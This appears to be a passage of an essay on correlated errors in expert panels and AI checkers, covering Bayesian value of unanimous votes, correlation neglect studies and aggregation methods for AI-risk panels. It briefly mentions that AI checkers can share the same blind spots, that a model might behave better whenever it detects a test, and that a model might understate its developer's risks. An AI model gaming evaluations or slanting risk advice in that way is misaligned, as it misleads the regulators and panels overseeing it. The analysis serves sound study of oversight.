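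Developers often use one AI model to check another, which fails when both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims, this happens with probability:

P(both accept a false claim) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, while lowering each checker's error rate to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate checker can therefore be more useful than a more independent one.

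Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found much the same in 15 models, reading each model's judgements from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly instead.

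### Models as forecasters

Forecasting is closer to what a risk panel does. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to 1.2 independent ones.

That correlation exaggerates how many mistakes the models share, because Spiro measured each forecast's distance from the outcome, counted as 0 or 100%. If every question were a coin toss and two forecasters said 50%, plus or minus unrelated slips of about 15 points, their errors would correlate at 0.92 because neither could predict the toss. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes a similar bias in trading, where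 models that researchers asked separately were too optimistic together.

Shared evidence can mislead models as well as people. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) examined three models that looked up how prediction-market questions had turned out. Their errors correlated at 0.53 to 0.69, typically because the evidence they retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

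An organisation can get somewhat better advice by choosing models that make different errors. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts, while Grok 4's were less like the others. Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy, but leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Aitchison and colleagues chose the combination on the same questions they used to score it, so the advantage may be smaller on new questions.

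Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, got better results from weighting than Kohli did. Douven fitted weights for 15 models on older prediction-market questions and tested them on 94 newer ones, whose outcomes the models could not have seen in training. The weighted forecast beat each model on its own. Models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights. Nine of the 15 got negative weights, so a high probability from any of those nine lowered the combined forecast.

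The combined forecast was still poor, with an average squared error of 0.241, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to every question. A plain average of the models scored 0.313, worse than that constant answer. Learning weights can therefore make use of known error patterns, as Lundberg's theory suggests, but here it mostly corrected bad forecasts.

### Panellists who ask the same model

Members of a human panel can lose independence by using the same AI model, even if they never talk to each other. If nine members each ask it to summarise a long safety report and every summary leaves out the same warning, they have in effect relied on a shared briefing without deciding to. Some panels use AI openly, as the Delphi study of 272 experts did to summarise comments.

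*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less varied. The effect may depend on the assistant. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), a small study, writers who worked with deliberately varied AI personas did not converge. Neither result transfers directly to expert judgement, where convergence is a gain if the experts converge on the right answer.

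*Unanimously Bullish* cites a finding from financial markets, where judgements can be wrong: after ChatGPT's launch, trading in firms that are hard to analyse became more one-sided. Investors relying on the same models could have caused this, but so could other changes in the market.

Spiro looked for the effect among human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but also towards the actual outcomes. After Spiro accounted for the movement towards the outcomes, the remaining shift towards the models' forecasts was too small to distinguish from zero.

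This test could easily have missed a real influence, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. It also used the first community forecast after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4o. Metaculus users are more accurate than the models, so they have less reason to defer to the models than most panellists might.

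Spiro also found that human forecasters were making errors much like the models' before ChatGPT existed. The two patterns of bias correlated at 0.87 across five subject areas. Five areas are too few to establish the similarity firmly, but models trained on human writing could well reproduce human mistakes. If so, adding a model to a human panel would add less independence than adding a different kind of expert.

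### Better members, worse panel

An AI assistant can make every member of a panel more accurate and still make the panel less accurate. Suppose an AI model is right 80% of the time, and each of nine members independently has a one-half probability of following it on each question. Otherwise, members use their own judgement, which is right 70% of the time, so each member's accuracy rises to 75%. The table assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the members' own.

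| Panel | Each member | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Independent members, no AI | 70% | 90% |
| Independent members, each with a separate, independent AI model | 75% | 95% |
| Independent members, all with the same AI model | 75% | 83% |
| A quarter of questions mislead everyone badly, no AI | 70% | 75% |
| A quarter of questions mislead everyone badly, all with the same AI model | 75% | 80% |

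For independent members, the shared model lowers the panel's accuracy by 7 points because, as with the opinion leader in Karge's analysis, the majority is usually wrong when the model is. The model would have to be right 89% of the time for the panel to do as well as it did without AI. Giving members models from different companies would recover some of the lost accuracy, but the measured correlations suggest the panel would still fall well short of 95%.

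In the last two rows, members share errors before they consult any AI, and the same model improves the panel by 5 points. It sometimes gives the right answer on questions where nearly everyone would otherwise be wrong. Panels on frontier AI may be closer to this case, because their members already rely on many of the same sources.

The improvement would be smaller if the model had learned about AI risk from those same sources. The leading models also come from companies whose products these panels assess. If a model understated the risks of its developer's products, every member who relied on it would tend to underestimate those risks too, including members with no financial interest to declare.

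## How much agreement should move a decision-maker

A regulator or chief executive deciding whether a model should be released often sees how a panel voted but not how its members reached their views. Decision-makers in this position tend to trust unanimity. The FDA, for example, follows its committees' advice more often when they are unanimous. A unanimous vote deserves less extra weight the more easily all the members could have been wrong together.

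### What a unanimous vote is worth

Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and then all nine members of a panel say it is safe. By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, the regulator should multiply the odds of "safe" by this ratio:

P(all nine say "safe" if the model is safe) / P(all nine say "safe" if it is unsafe)

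If the members are independent and each is right 70% of the time, the ratio is:

0.7⁹ / 0.3⁹ = (7/3)⁹ ≈ 2,050

The regulator should then be 99.95% confident that the model is safe.

Now take the panel from the earlier example of shared evidence. Its members are also right 70% of the time, but they all read the same file, which misleads 10% of the time, and each reads it correctly 75% of the time. The two probabilities become:

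If the model is safe: 0.9 × 0.75⁹ + 0.1 × 0.25⁹ = 0.0676
If the model is unsafe: 0.1 × 0.75⁹ + 0.9 × 0.25⁹ = 0.0075

The ratio is only 9, so the regulator should be 90% confident. A regulator who wrongly assumed independence would put the chance of being wrong at one in 2,000, when it is one in ten. Adding members would not help, because the panel cannot be more reliable than the file it relies on.

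The effective number of judgements is a poor guide to how far a unanimous vote should move the odds. The nine members who share a file have an error correlation of 0.11 and an effective number of 4.8, but treating their votes as 4.8 independent ones would multiply the odds by about 61, nearly seven times the correct factor. The correct factor depends on how often all nine are wrong together, which pairwise correlation doesn't determine.

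If an unsafe model has a 1% chance of getting "safe" votes from all nine experts, unanimity can multiply the odds that a model is safe by at most 100, because a safe model's chance of getting those votes can't exceed 100%. To justify a larger shift, a regulator needs a reason to think that a shared failure is rarer than 1%, and the number of votes doesn't provide one.

### When any member can block a release

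A cautious company might release a model only if all nine members call it safe. The table compares this rule with two weaker ones, for independent members and for members who share the file.

| "Safe" votes needed | Unsafe model passes: independent | Unsafe model passes: same evidence | Safe model blocked: independent | Safe model blocked: same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 9.9% | 13.9% | 9.9% | 13.9% |
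| 7 of 9 | 0.43% | 6.1% | 54% | 46% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.002% | 0.75% | 96% | 93% |

When any member can block, an unsafe model gets past independent members about once in 50,000 cases (0.3⁹) and past members who share the file about once in 130. Sharing evidence makes this error about 380 times as likely, compared with 1.4 times under majority voting. Independent members often make enough mistakes to produce a wrong majority, but they almost never all make the same mistake on the same case. Nearly all the risk that remains under the blocking rule comes from whatever the members have in common.

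Requiring unanimity also blocks nearly every safe model, because one mistaken objection is enough. When members share evidence, unanimity barely reduces the share of approved models that are unsafe. If half of all models are unsafe, 10.2% of those with at least seven "safe" votes are unsafe, compared with 10.0% of those with all nine. Raising the threshold from seven votes to nine blocks seven-eighths of the models that would otherwise have passed, and it blocks safe and unsafe ones at almost the same rate. With independent members, the same change would cut the unsafe share from 0.9% to 0.05%.

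Correlation matters most when one kind of error does far more harm than the other. If releasing an unsafe model does 1,000 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, the regulator should approve a release only when the odds that the model is safe are above 1,000 to 1. Starting from even odds, a unanimous vote of nine independent members is enough, but an 8–1 vote is not. If the members share the file, even a unanimous vote is not enough, and the regulator should withhold the model. If the two errors did equal harm, the regulator would follow the majority whether or not the members were independent.

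All these figures assume that members vote honestly. In 1998, the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that jurors who must be unanimous to convict may have a reason to vote against their own evidence. On the AI panel, a member's objection changes the outcome only if the other eight all vote "safe", and in that case their votes probably outweigh the member's own worrying evidence. If nine independent members reason this way and consider an unsafe release and a needless delay equally bad, those with worrying evidence will vote "safe" 77% of the time. An unsafe model then passes 20% of the time, twice as often as under an honest majority vote. Members who fear an unsafe release much more than a delay will object more readily, so the problem is smaller on such a panel.

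### When agreement is too good to be true

More agreement can even justify less confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical laboratory test of whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. The test is wrong 30% of the time, but 1% of pots contain a contaminant that makes it return "Britain" 90% of the time wherever they were made. Starting from even odds, five "Britain" results out of five make a British origin 95% likely. With nine out of nine, the probability falls to 92%, and with 20 out of 20 it falls to 62%, because a longer run of identical results makes it more likely that the pot is contaminated.

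The same arithmetic applies to nine panellists who are each right 70% of the time. In 1% of cases, something such as a selective briefing pushes them towards "safe", and each then votes "safe" 90% of the time whatever the truth. The table shows how much each possible vote count should multiply the odds that the model is safe.

| Vote ("safe"–"unsafe") | Independent members | Same evidence, misleading 10% of the time | 1% chance of a push towards "safe" |
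|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 2,050 | 9.0 | 11 |
| 8–1 | 377 | 9.0 | 37 |
| 7–2 | 69 | 8.7 | 48 |
| 6–3 | 13 | 6.8 | 12 |
| 5–4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

In the last column, a 9–0 vote is weaker evidence than a 6–3 vote, because pushed members are unanimous for "safe" 39% of the time, while members judging a safe model independently are unanimous only 4% of the time. In the middle column, extra agreement never counts against the verdict, because misleading evidence produces no more agreement than good evidence does. Unanimity is therefore suspicious only if the failure we worry about would produce more agreement than the truth would.

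The direction of any shared influence on the members also matters. If a developer's briefing might push them towards "safe", a unanimous "unsafe" vote keeps its full weight of about 2,050. If the panel was recruited from people who were already worried about AI, a unanimous "unsafe" vote may deserve more suspicion than a unanimous "safe" vote.

Gunn and colleagues also apply the idea to police line-ups. In the experiments they use, witnesses identified the culprit 52% of the time. The researchers estimate that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect 13% of the time. If 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not, confidence in the suspect's guilt starts to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95%. The researchers see the same logic in a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges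 voted to condemn him. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, which concerns leaving time to find new points for the defence.

Nobody has measured how often or how hard something pushes an AI panel, so the figures in the last column are only illustrative. If pushed members could still tell safe models from unsafe ones slightly better than chance, a large enough unanimous panel would become convincing again. An 8–1 vote would lose its advantage if panels learned that readers trust them more when someone dissents, since they could easily arrange a dissent.

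### Why good panels usually look divided

Some readers make the opposite mistake and treat any disagreement as a sign that the experts don't know. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent and equally competent advisers will disagree. They count a panel as visibly divided if at least two members are on each side. With K members who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, this happens with probability:

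P(visible dissent) = 1 − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p) − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q)

If nine members judge independently and are each right 70% of the time, at least two of them will dissent from the majority on 80% of yes-or-no questions. Large panels are often divided even when their members are more accurate. With twenty independent members who are each right 90% of the time, at least two dissent on 61% of questions, although the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time.

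As a panel grows, a correct majority and visible dissent both become nearly certain, but dissent does so faster if members are right less than 80% of the time. If each of K members is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like pᴷ and the chance of a wrong majority roughly like (2√(pq))ᴷ. These rates are equal when p = 4q, or p = 0.8. Below that accuracy, a large enough panel is divided at least as often as its majority is right. When members are right 70% of the time, this first happens with 14 members.

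The size of the minority still matters. The majority of 14 such members is right 94% of the time overall but only 85% of the time when the vote is 8–6, so it is reasonable to be less confident after a narrow vote. Sasahara and colleagues also advise keeping a minority's warning visible if it concerns a serious risk. The specialists in the minority were right about Iraq's aluminium tubes.

Too little dissent over many votes can be a sign of correlated errors. The nine members who share a file are visibly divided 70% of the time, compared with 80% for independent members of the same accuracy. A single vote can't show that difference, and easier questions or more accurate members would also reduce dissent. FDA committees averaged about 13 votes per question and were unanimous 29% of the time, even when everyone voted at once. If members voted independently and were equally accurate on every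 question, each would have to be right about 91% of the time for the committee to agree that often. The FDA's members may have been that accurate, the questions may have varied in difficulty, or the members may have shared errors.

### Whether followers add weight

A panel may include members who have adopted someone else's view. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that the agreement of uncritical followers adds no evidence for their leader's claim, however many of them there are. If a follower would repeat the claim whether it was true or false, the repetition doesn't help anyone tell which it is. A follower's agreement does add evidence if the follower is more likely to accept the leader's true claims than the false ones.

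David Coady replied in 2006 that followers may have chosen their leader well. Consider two outside evaluators of AI models, one right 90% of the time and the other right 50% of the time. The regulator doesn't know which is which. When evaluator A says "safe", the regulator can only assume an accuracy of 70%, the average of the two, and multiply the odds that the model is safe by about 2.3. A panel member who can't assess AI models herself has worked with both evaluators and can pick the better one 80% of the time. She picks A and repeats its verdict. A's expected accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%, so the regulator should multiply the original odds by about 4.6 instead of 2.3.

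Her agreement adds weight even though she would have repeated anything A said. This is a bigger problem for Goldman's conclusion about followers than for his formal test. Before the regulator knows whom she trusts, there is a 59% chance that she has chosen A if A's verdict is true, but only 30% if it is false, so her choice helps to separate true verdicts from false ones. Once the regulator knows her choice and has allowed for it, her agreement with A's next verdict adds nothing, as Goldman said.

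If nine members choose separately and all pick A, the regulator can be almost certain that A is the better evaluator. But A is still wrong 10% of the time, so their agreement can't multiply the odds by more than 9, the same limit as for nine people reading the shared file. If they all chose A because of its reputation, their nine choices are little better evidence that A is the better evaluator than one choice would be.

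In 2013, Jennifer Lackey defended followers differently, arguing that people who depend on the same source can each assess it critically and watch for signs that it is wrong. Suppose A is known to be the better evaluator, and each of nine members would accept all its true "safe" verdicts but independently reject a fifth of the false ones. If all nine accept a verdict, the odds should be multiplied by 9/0.8⁹, or about 67, instead of the 9 justified by A's verdict alone. These members pass Goldman's test, so the disagreement is mainly about how many real followers are like them. The agreement of the member who chose A carefully but can't assess its work gets no extra weight for alertness, because she would not notice A's mistakes.

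Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) considers whether, before hearing people's opinions, we should have expected them to agree. If we could have predicted with certainty that two people would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief should carry only as much weight as one person's. This sensibly implies that the agreement of the member who follows A counts if the regulator didn't know whom she would follow, but adds nothing if it did.

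Agreement that is predictable but not certain can still be strong evidence. Two independent experts who are each right 99.9% of the time will agree on 99.8% of questions, yet the second expert's agreement raises the odds that the first is right from 999:1 to about 1,000,000:1. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the second expert would have been to agree if the first had been wrong.

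Many AI panels rely on METR. A member's decision to trust it is evidence of its reliability only if the member had a real alternative, and few members have one. A member who could spot a flaw in METR's methods, and would say so, provides more evidence than one who has only heard good things about it.

### How people respond to repeated opinions

Psychologists and economists have tested for correlation neglect by checking whether people give less weight to opinions that share a source. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate a number from four computer-generated signals. In one task, the true number was 10 and the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group saw those four signals. The other saw the 12 and its average with each of the other three, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6.

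The second group could work out the original signals from its messages, so both groups had the same information. Everyone had passed a quiz on how the messages were made. Anyone who just averaged the second group's messages would give the 12 too much weight and answer 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap between messages and 1 means ignoring it. Among 188 participants, overlapping messages raised the average score by 0.38. Most people either corrected almost fully or hardly at all. Tripling the payments made participants take longer but didn't reduce the bias. The median score was 0.68 in the main experiment, but 0.39 and 0.24 in two later versions.

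Participants' difficulty was mostly in noticing the overlap. The bias disappeared when they had only two signals and two messages, and returned when they received four messages based on two signals. It shrank by 0.25 when the same people switched between overlapping and separate messages, which drew their attention to the difference. Readers of expert advice on AI usually face a harder task, because they have dozens of overlapping sources and no explanation of how they overlap.

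Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, ran five experiments on written arguments, each with 240 American adults split into three groups. The first group read four articles that supported a claim, each citing a different source, and one that opposed it. The second read the same mix, but all four supporting articles cited a single source. The third read one article on each side. The table shows how much more confident the first two groups were than the third, on a 100-point scale.

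| Claim | Four sources | One source |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy will improve | +15 | +13 |
| Sweden should adopt a tax policy (student essays) | +12 | +11 |
| Japan's economy, after participants identified the sources | +14 | +11 |
| Japan's economy, only participants who had called separate sources more believable | +20 | +14 |
| A bear was at a school | +23 | +4 |

In the first experiment, the increases were 0.74 and 0.61 standard deviations, and the two-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. Participants could usually identify the sources the articles cited, so forgetting doesn't explain the result. The six-point gap in the fourth row was not statistically significant either, but that comparison included only 79 people, so the result doesn't show that participants ignored the difference.

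People did discount repetition when the claim was that someone had seen a bear. A second report of the same sighting adds nothing, whereas several writers who cite the same economist may have chosen a good one. Yousif and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have reasoned this way, which is Coady's argument, so the illusion may be partly a reasonable inference. Forecasts about AI risk are more like the economic claims than the bear sighting, because nobody can check them by looking.

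Later studies have had mixed results. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), showed people up to ten social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops. The first few posts had a similar effect whether they cited one expert or several. After that, confidence kept rising when posts cited new experts but levelled off when they kept citing the same one. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, found a similar pattern. The experiments had 132 and 146 participants.

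In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (Connor Desai et al., 2025), 78 American adults judged 60 real claims. Most were insensitive to whether a consensus was independent, and only 23% were consistently more persuaded by independent agreement.

People are also more likely to overlook repetition when they like the message. Bolte and Fan (2022) gave participants signals about their own performance on an IQ test, some of which came from the same source. Participants underestimated how often identical signals shared a source, especially when the signals were flattering. The published version, *Motivated mislearning* (2024), found no significant effect of this kind on participants' beliefs about their scores. A company hoping to release a model could similarly miss overlap among reassuring reports, although these experiments did not test that sort of decision.

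Asking a second committee to interpret the first one's vote may not help much. In *Too Good to Be True* (not the study by Gunn and colleagues), Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026) gave people evidence that could mislead them if too much of it pointed the same way. Individuals made poor decisions, and groups of three did about as badly.

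## Procedures that restore independent judgement, and their costs

Readers of expert advice are bad at correcting for errors the experts share, so it is better for a panel to prevent those errors while it works. The right remedy depends on why the experts make the same errors. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another but doesn't correct a misleading test report. New tests won't help if the members all defer to the chair.

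### Judging before talking

The easiest remedy is to have each member write down a judgement before hearing anyone else's. This records what members thought at the start, whereas the FDA's simultaneous votes protect their independence only at the end of the discussion. A chair who compares the written judgements with the final votes can see who changed their minds and ask whether a new fact or the size of the majority persuaded them.

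The Delphi method, which the study of 272 AI experts used, spreads this over several anonymous rounds. The organiser usually takes the mean or median of the final answers. According to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015), Rowe, Wright and McColl found in 2005 that giving people statistics or arguments as feedback made them more accurate than giving them no feedback.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) reported a less encouraging result in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They seated 144 Zurich students in isolated cubicles, in groups of 12, and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for good estimates. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. When students saw other people's estimates, their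 own moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group's estimate did not become significantly more accurate.

A simple identity connects these findings:

(error of the average)² = average of the members' squared errors − variance of their estimates

Suppose a safeguard will stop 60% of attacks, and three experts estimate 50%, 70% and 90%. Their average estimate is 70%, which is 10 points too high. Its squared error, 100, equals the mean of the experts' squared errors (367) minus the variance of their estimates (267). After seeing one another's figures, the experts revise their estimates to 65%, 70% and 75%. The mean squared error falls to 117 and the variance to 17, so the average estimate is still 10 points too high. The experts are individually more accurate on average, but someone reading their advice now sees a range of 65% to 75%, which excludes the true figure,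 instead of 50% to 90%, which included it.

### When influence helps

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in 2017 that social influence can also improve a group's average estimate. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes their experiment with 1,360 people, most of them in online networks of 40. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, saw the average estimate of their direct contacts, and revised their answers twice. In networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, the average person's error by 23%, and the error of the group's mean by 10%.

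The mean improved because people with poor first estimates revised them more, so the group moved towards its accurate members' estimates. In other networks, where one person had far more contacts than anyone else, the group's mean improved if that person's estimate was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and otherwise got worse. Becker also calculates that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement reliably.

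Committee members usually talk instead of exchanging numerical estimates, and some talk much more than others. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, assigned 4,000 people to groups of 20, which either chatted online for three minutes or exchanged only numerical estimates. When most first estimates were on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, chatting improved the mean in 69% of groups, compared with only 40% when most were on the other side. The results of exchanging numbers depended much less on where the first estimates lay, but the mean improved in only 45% of groups, which is no better than chance.

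Groups that chatted were more likely to improve if their most talkative member's initial estimate was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth. But talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones, as the correlation between talkativeness and accuracy was about 0.05. A committee whose discussion follows its most frequent speaker therefore relies on someone who may be no more accurate than the other members.

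Letting one person dominate a discussion is likely to improve a group's average estimate when a few wild guesses distort it. In the Zurich experiment, the students' first guesses at the number of assaults in Switzerland in 2006 averaged 135,051, although the true number was 9,272 and the median guess was 4,000. A discussion dominated by one student would, in most cases, have pulled that average towards the truth. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found more generally that concentrated influence helped when first estimates had a long tail of extreme values, and evenly spread influence helped when they didn't.

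A chair can check for such a tail before opening the discussion, since this requires only the first estimates, not the right answer. Taking the geometric mean is a simpler solution than letting one person dominate, and extreme values affect it much less than the arithmetic mean. It gave an estimate of 6,039 assaults.

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports the most striking result in favour of discussion. At a live event, 5,180 people estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and groups of five then had one minute to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers.

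Four short conversations could do this because averaging 1,400 guesses removes nearly all the random error but leaves any bias that people share, and discussion reduced that bias. Answering a second time without discussion lowered the error of the average by less than 3%. In a follow-up experiment with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their agreement.

The groups also stayed separate. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but less alike between groups. Averaging revised answers that each came from a different group gave 26% less error than averaging the same number of answers from a few groups.

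These experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. The Zurich students saw numbers without reasons, and all 12 members of a group received the same feedback. Influence helped when accurate people held on to their estimates, or when people exchanged arguments in several groups that couldn't copy one another. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites evidence that small groups can be more accurate than large ones, depending on how strongly individuals lean towards the wrong answer.

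A nine-member panel is too small to use this method fully. The benefit appeared only with three groups of five. The answers of one or two groups were no more accurate than the average of five or ten separate first answers. The UN's panel of 40 is large enough, but its working groups cover different subjects and are open to every member. The panel would have to give several closed groups the same question. We also don't know how well results from strangers answering trivia questions apply to experts who have argued with one another for years.

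### Getting new evidence

Neither these procedures nor a different voting rule can correct a misleading test report that everyone has read. The votes reflect only what members learned from the file, so requiring a majority or unanimity, or giving experts extra weight, can at best recover what an ideal reader would conclude from it. In the earlier example, that conclusion is right 90% of the time.

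A second panel with its own tests can do better. Suppose a company releases a model only if two panels of nine both approve it by majority vote. As before, each file has a 10% chance of being misleading, and each member has a 75% chance of reading it correctly. The last row assumes that the two sets of tests mislead independently of each other.

| Who must approve | Unsafe model released | Safe model held back |
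|---|---|---|
| One panel | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Two panels with the same file | 9.3% | 18.6% |
| Two panels, each with its own tests | 1.9% | 25.9% |

A second panel that reads the same file as the first can correct misreadings but not errors in the file. If it uses its own tests, it can catch both, but the two panels together would hold back almost twice as many safe models as one panel would. If safe and unsafe models are equally common, the extra delays are worth it whenever an unsafe release does more harm than a needless delay, ignoring the cost of testing.

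The calculation rests on an optimistic assumption about how different the tests are. If half of all misleading results came from a fault common to both sets of tests, the two panels would release 5.4% of unsafe models instead of 1.9%. Such a fault would arise if a model behaved better whenever it detected a test. A second team should therefore choose its own methods as well as run its own tests, and it needs access to the model, not just to the developer's results.

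Dividing the existing evidence into separate packs costs less but achieves less. Even if each of three packs were as reliable as the whole file and their errors were independent, giving each pack to three of the nine members would raise the majority's accuracy only from 86% to 88%. In practice, a third of the file will usually be less reliable than the whole. A chair can avoid most of that loss by having members judge their own packs first, then share all the packs and judge again. The first judgements show whether different parts of the evidence support the same conclusion, and the final ones use all of it.

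### Recruiting people whose errors differ

Suppose three members of one professional circle each typically miss by 12 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their average typically misses by 9.8 points. The table shows what happens when a fourth person joins and the chair gives all four equal weight.

| Fourth member | Own typical error (points) | Correlation with the others | Typical error of the average (points) |
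|---|---|---|---|
| Strong colleague from the same circle | 10 | 0.5 | 9.1 |
| Fairly accurate outsider | 16 | 0 | 8.4 |
| Inaccurate outsider | 28 | 0 | 10.1 |

As in the earlier example, the fairly accurate outsider improves the panel more than the strong colleague does, but the inaccurate outsider makes it worse. Here an outsider helps more than the colleague does if their typical error is below about 21 points, and harms the panel if it is above about 26.

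A chair can rarely place a candidate on this scale, because few people have a record of forecasts on similar questions. Without such a record, the chair has to rely on signs such as training, employer and sources of information, but a candidate can differ from the panel in all of these and still share its errors. An outsider also has no influence on a majority vote if the other three members always vote together.

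Better weights can reduce the risk. If the chair knew that the inaccurate outsider typically missed by 28 points, the best weight for that person's estimate would be 11% instead of 25%. With that weight, the average would typically miss by 9.2 points, less than it did before the outsider joined.

### Correcting the panel's summary

Weighting members' estimates can also reduce double counting when their errors are correlated. For example, a panel might have three equally accurate members who each typically miss by 12 points. Two of them make nearly the same errors, with a correlation of 0.9, and the third's errors are independent of theirs. The weights that minimise the expected squared error are about 26% for each of the similar members and 49% for the independent one, which treats the pair almost as one person. The panel's typical error falls from 8.8 points with equal weights to 8.4 with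 these weights.

In *Mathematical Aggregation of Probabilistic Expert Judgements*, Ganguly (2017) developed two ways to estimate weights for experts whose errors correlate. Highly correlated experts got less weight than independent or negatively correlated ones. In a case study of an ageing bridge, however, the weights of four experts on one test ranged only from 0.20 to 0.29, so the weighted result could not differ much from a plain average.

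Organisers who have enough past forecasts to score can instead weight people by accuracy. Over two seasons of a forecasting tournament, Atanasov (2017) compared asking people for probabilities with letting them trade in a prediction market, where prices serve as forecasts. Market prices beat the plain average of people's forecasts, but teams' forecasts beat the market after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and better forecasters and corrected for systematic over- or underconfidence. Scores are a weaker guide on existential risk, because forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relation to their long-run estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

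*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) presents a correction that needs no past record. The earlier example of nine members who each average four test results shows how it works. The two shared results average 80% and the private ones 60%, so the members' estimates average 70%, but all 20 results together average 62%. The chair has seen none of the results.

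The chair asks each member for their own estimate and their guess at the average of the others' estimates. A member whose own estimate is 70% knows that the others have also seen the two results averaging 80%. She hasn't seen their private results, so she expects those to average 70%, her own best estimate of the truth. Each of the others gives equal weight to shared and private results, so she guesses that their estimates will average 75%. Members with different private results will make different guesses, but the nine guesses together will also average 75%.

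The members' estimates are thus 5 points lower than they expected of one another. This means that the private evidence was less favourable than the shared evidence, which had raised everyone's estimate. The correction moves the average by the same 5 points, away from the shared evidence:

Corrected estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average guess)
= 70 + (70 − 75) = 65%

Palley and Soll call this the minimal pivot because it makes the smallest correction their theory supports. In a large group, the full correction is the 5-point gap divided by the weight members give their private evidence. Here that weight is one half, so the estimate would move 10 points to 60%. This slightly overshoots the 62% that all the evidence supports, because nine members' private results are a limited sample.

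A chair usually doesn't know that weight. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes doubling the gap in every case, which also gives 60% here. Rilling proved that in a large crowd whose members reason as the model assumes, doubling the gap never has a larger expected squared error than the plain average, whereas multiplying it by more than two sometimes does.

Rilling tested both corrections on data from 12 experiments. Doubling the gap was more accurate than the plain average in all 12, though two of the differences could easily be due to chance. It reduced the typical error from 419 to 382 calories for estimates of the calories in pictured food, and from 7.5 to 5.3 points in one set of estimates about biased coins. It made almost no difference for basketball results.

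Those experiments had 46 to 165 judges. But on a panel of nine, one guess that is 27 points too high raises the average guess by 3 points and lowers the doubled correction by 6. Rare events are also difficult. Palley and Soll report in their online appendix that the minimal pivot worked best for coins that came up heads about half the time and less well for coins that nearly always fell the same way. Panels on AI catastrophes often deal with probabilities close to zero.

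The chair also has to ask both questions before members talk, because afterwards they will know one another's views. If members all have the same evidence, they expect everyone to agree, and the correction is zero however misleading that evidence is.

### Red teams and real opponents

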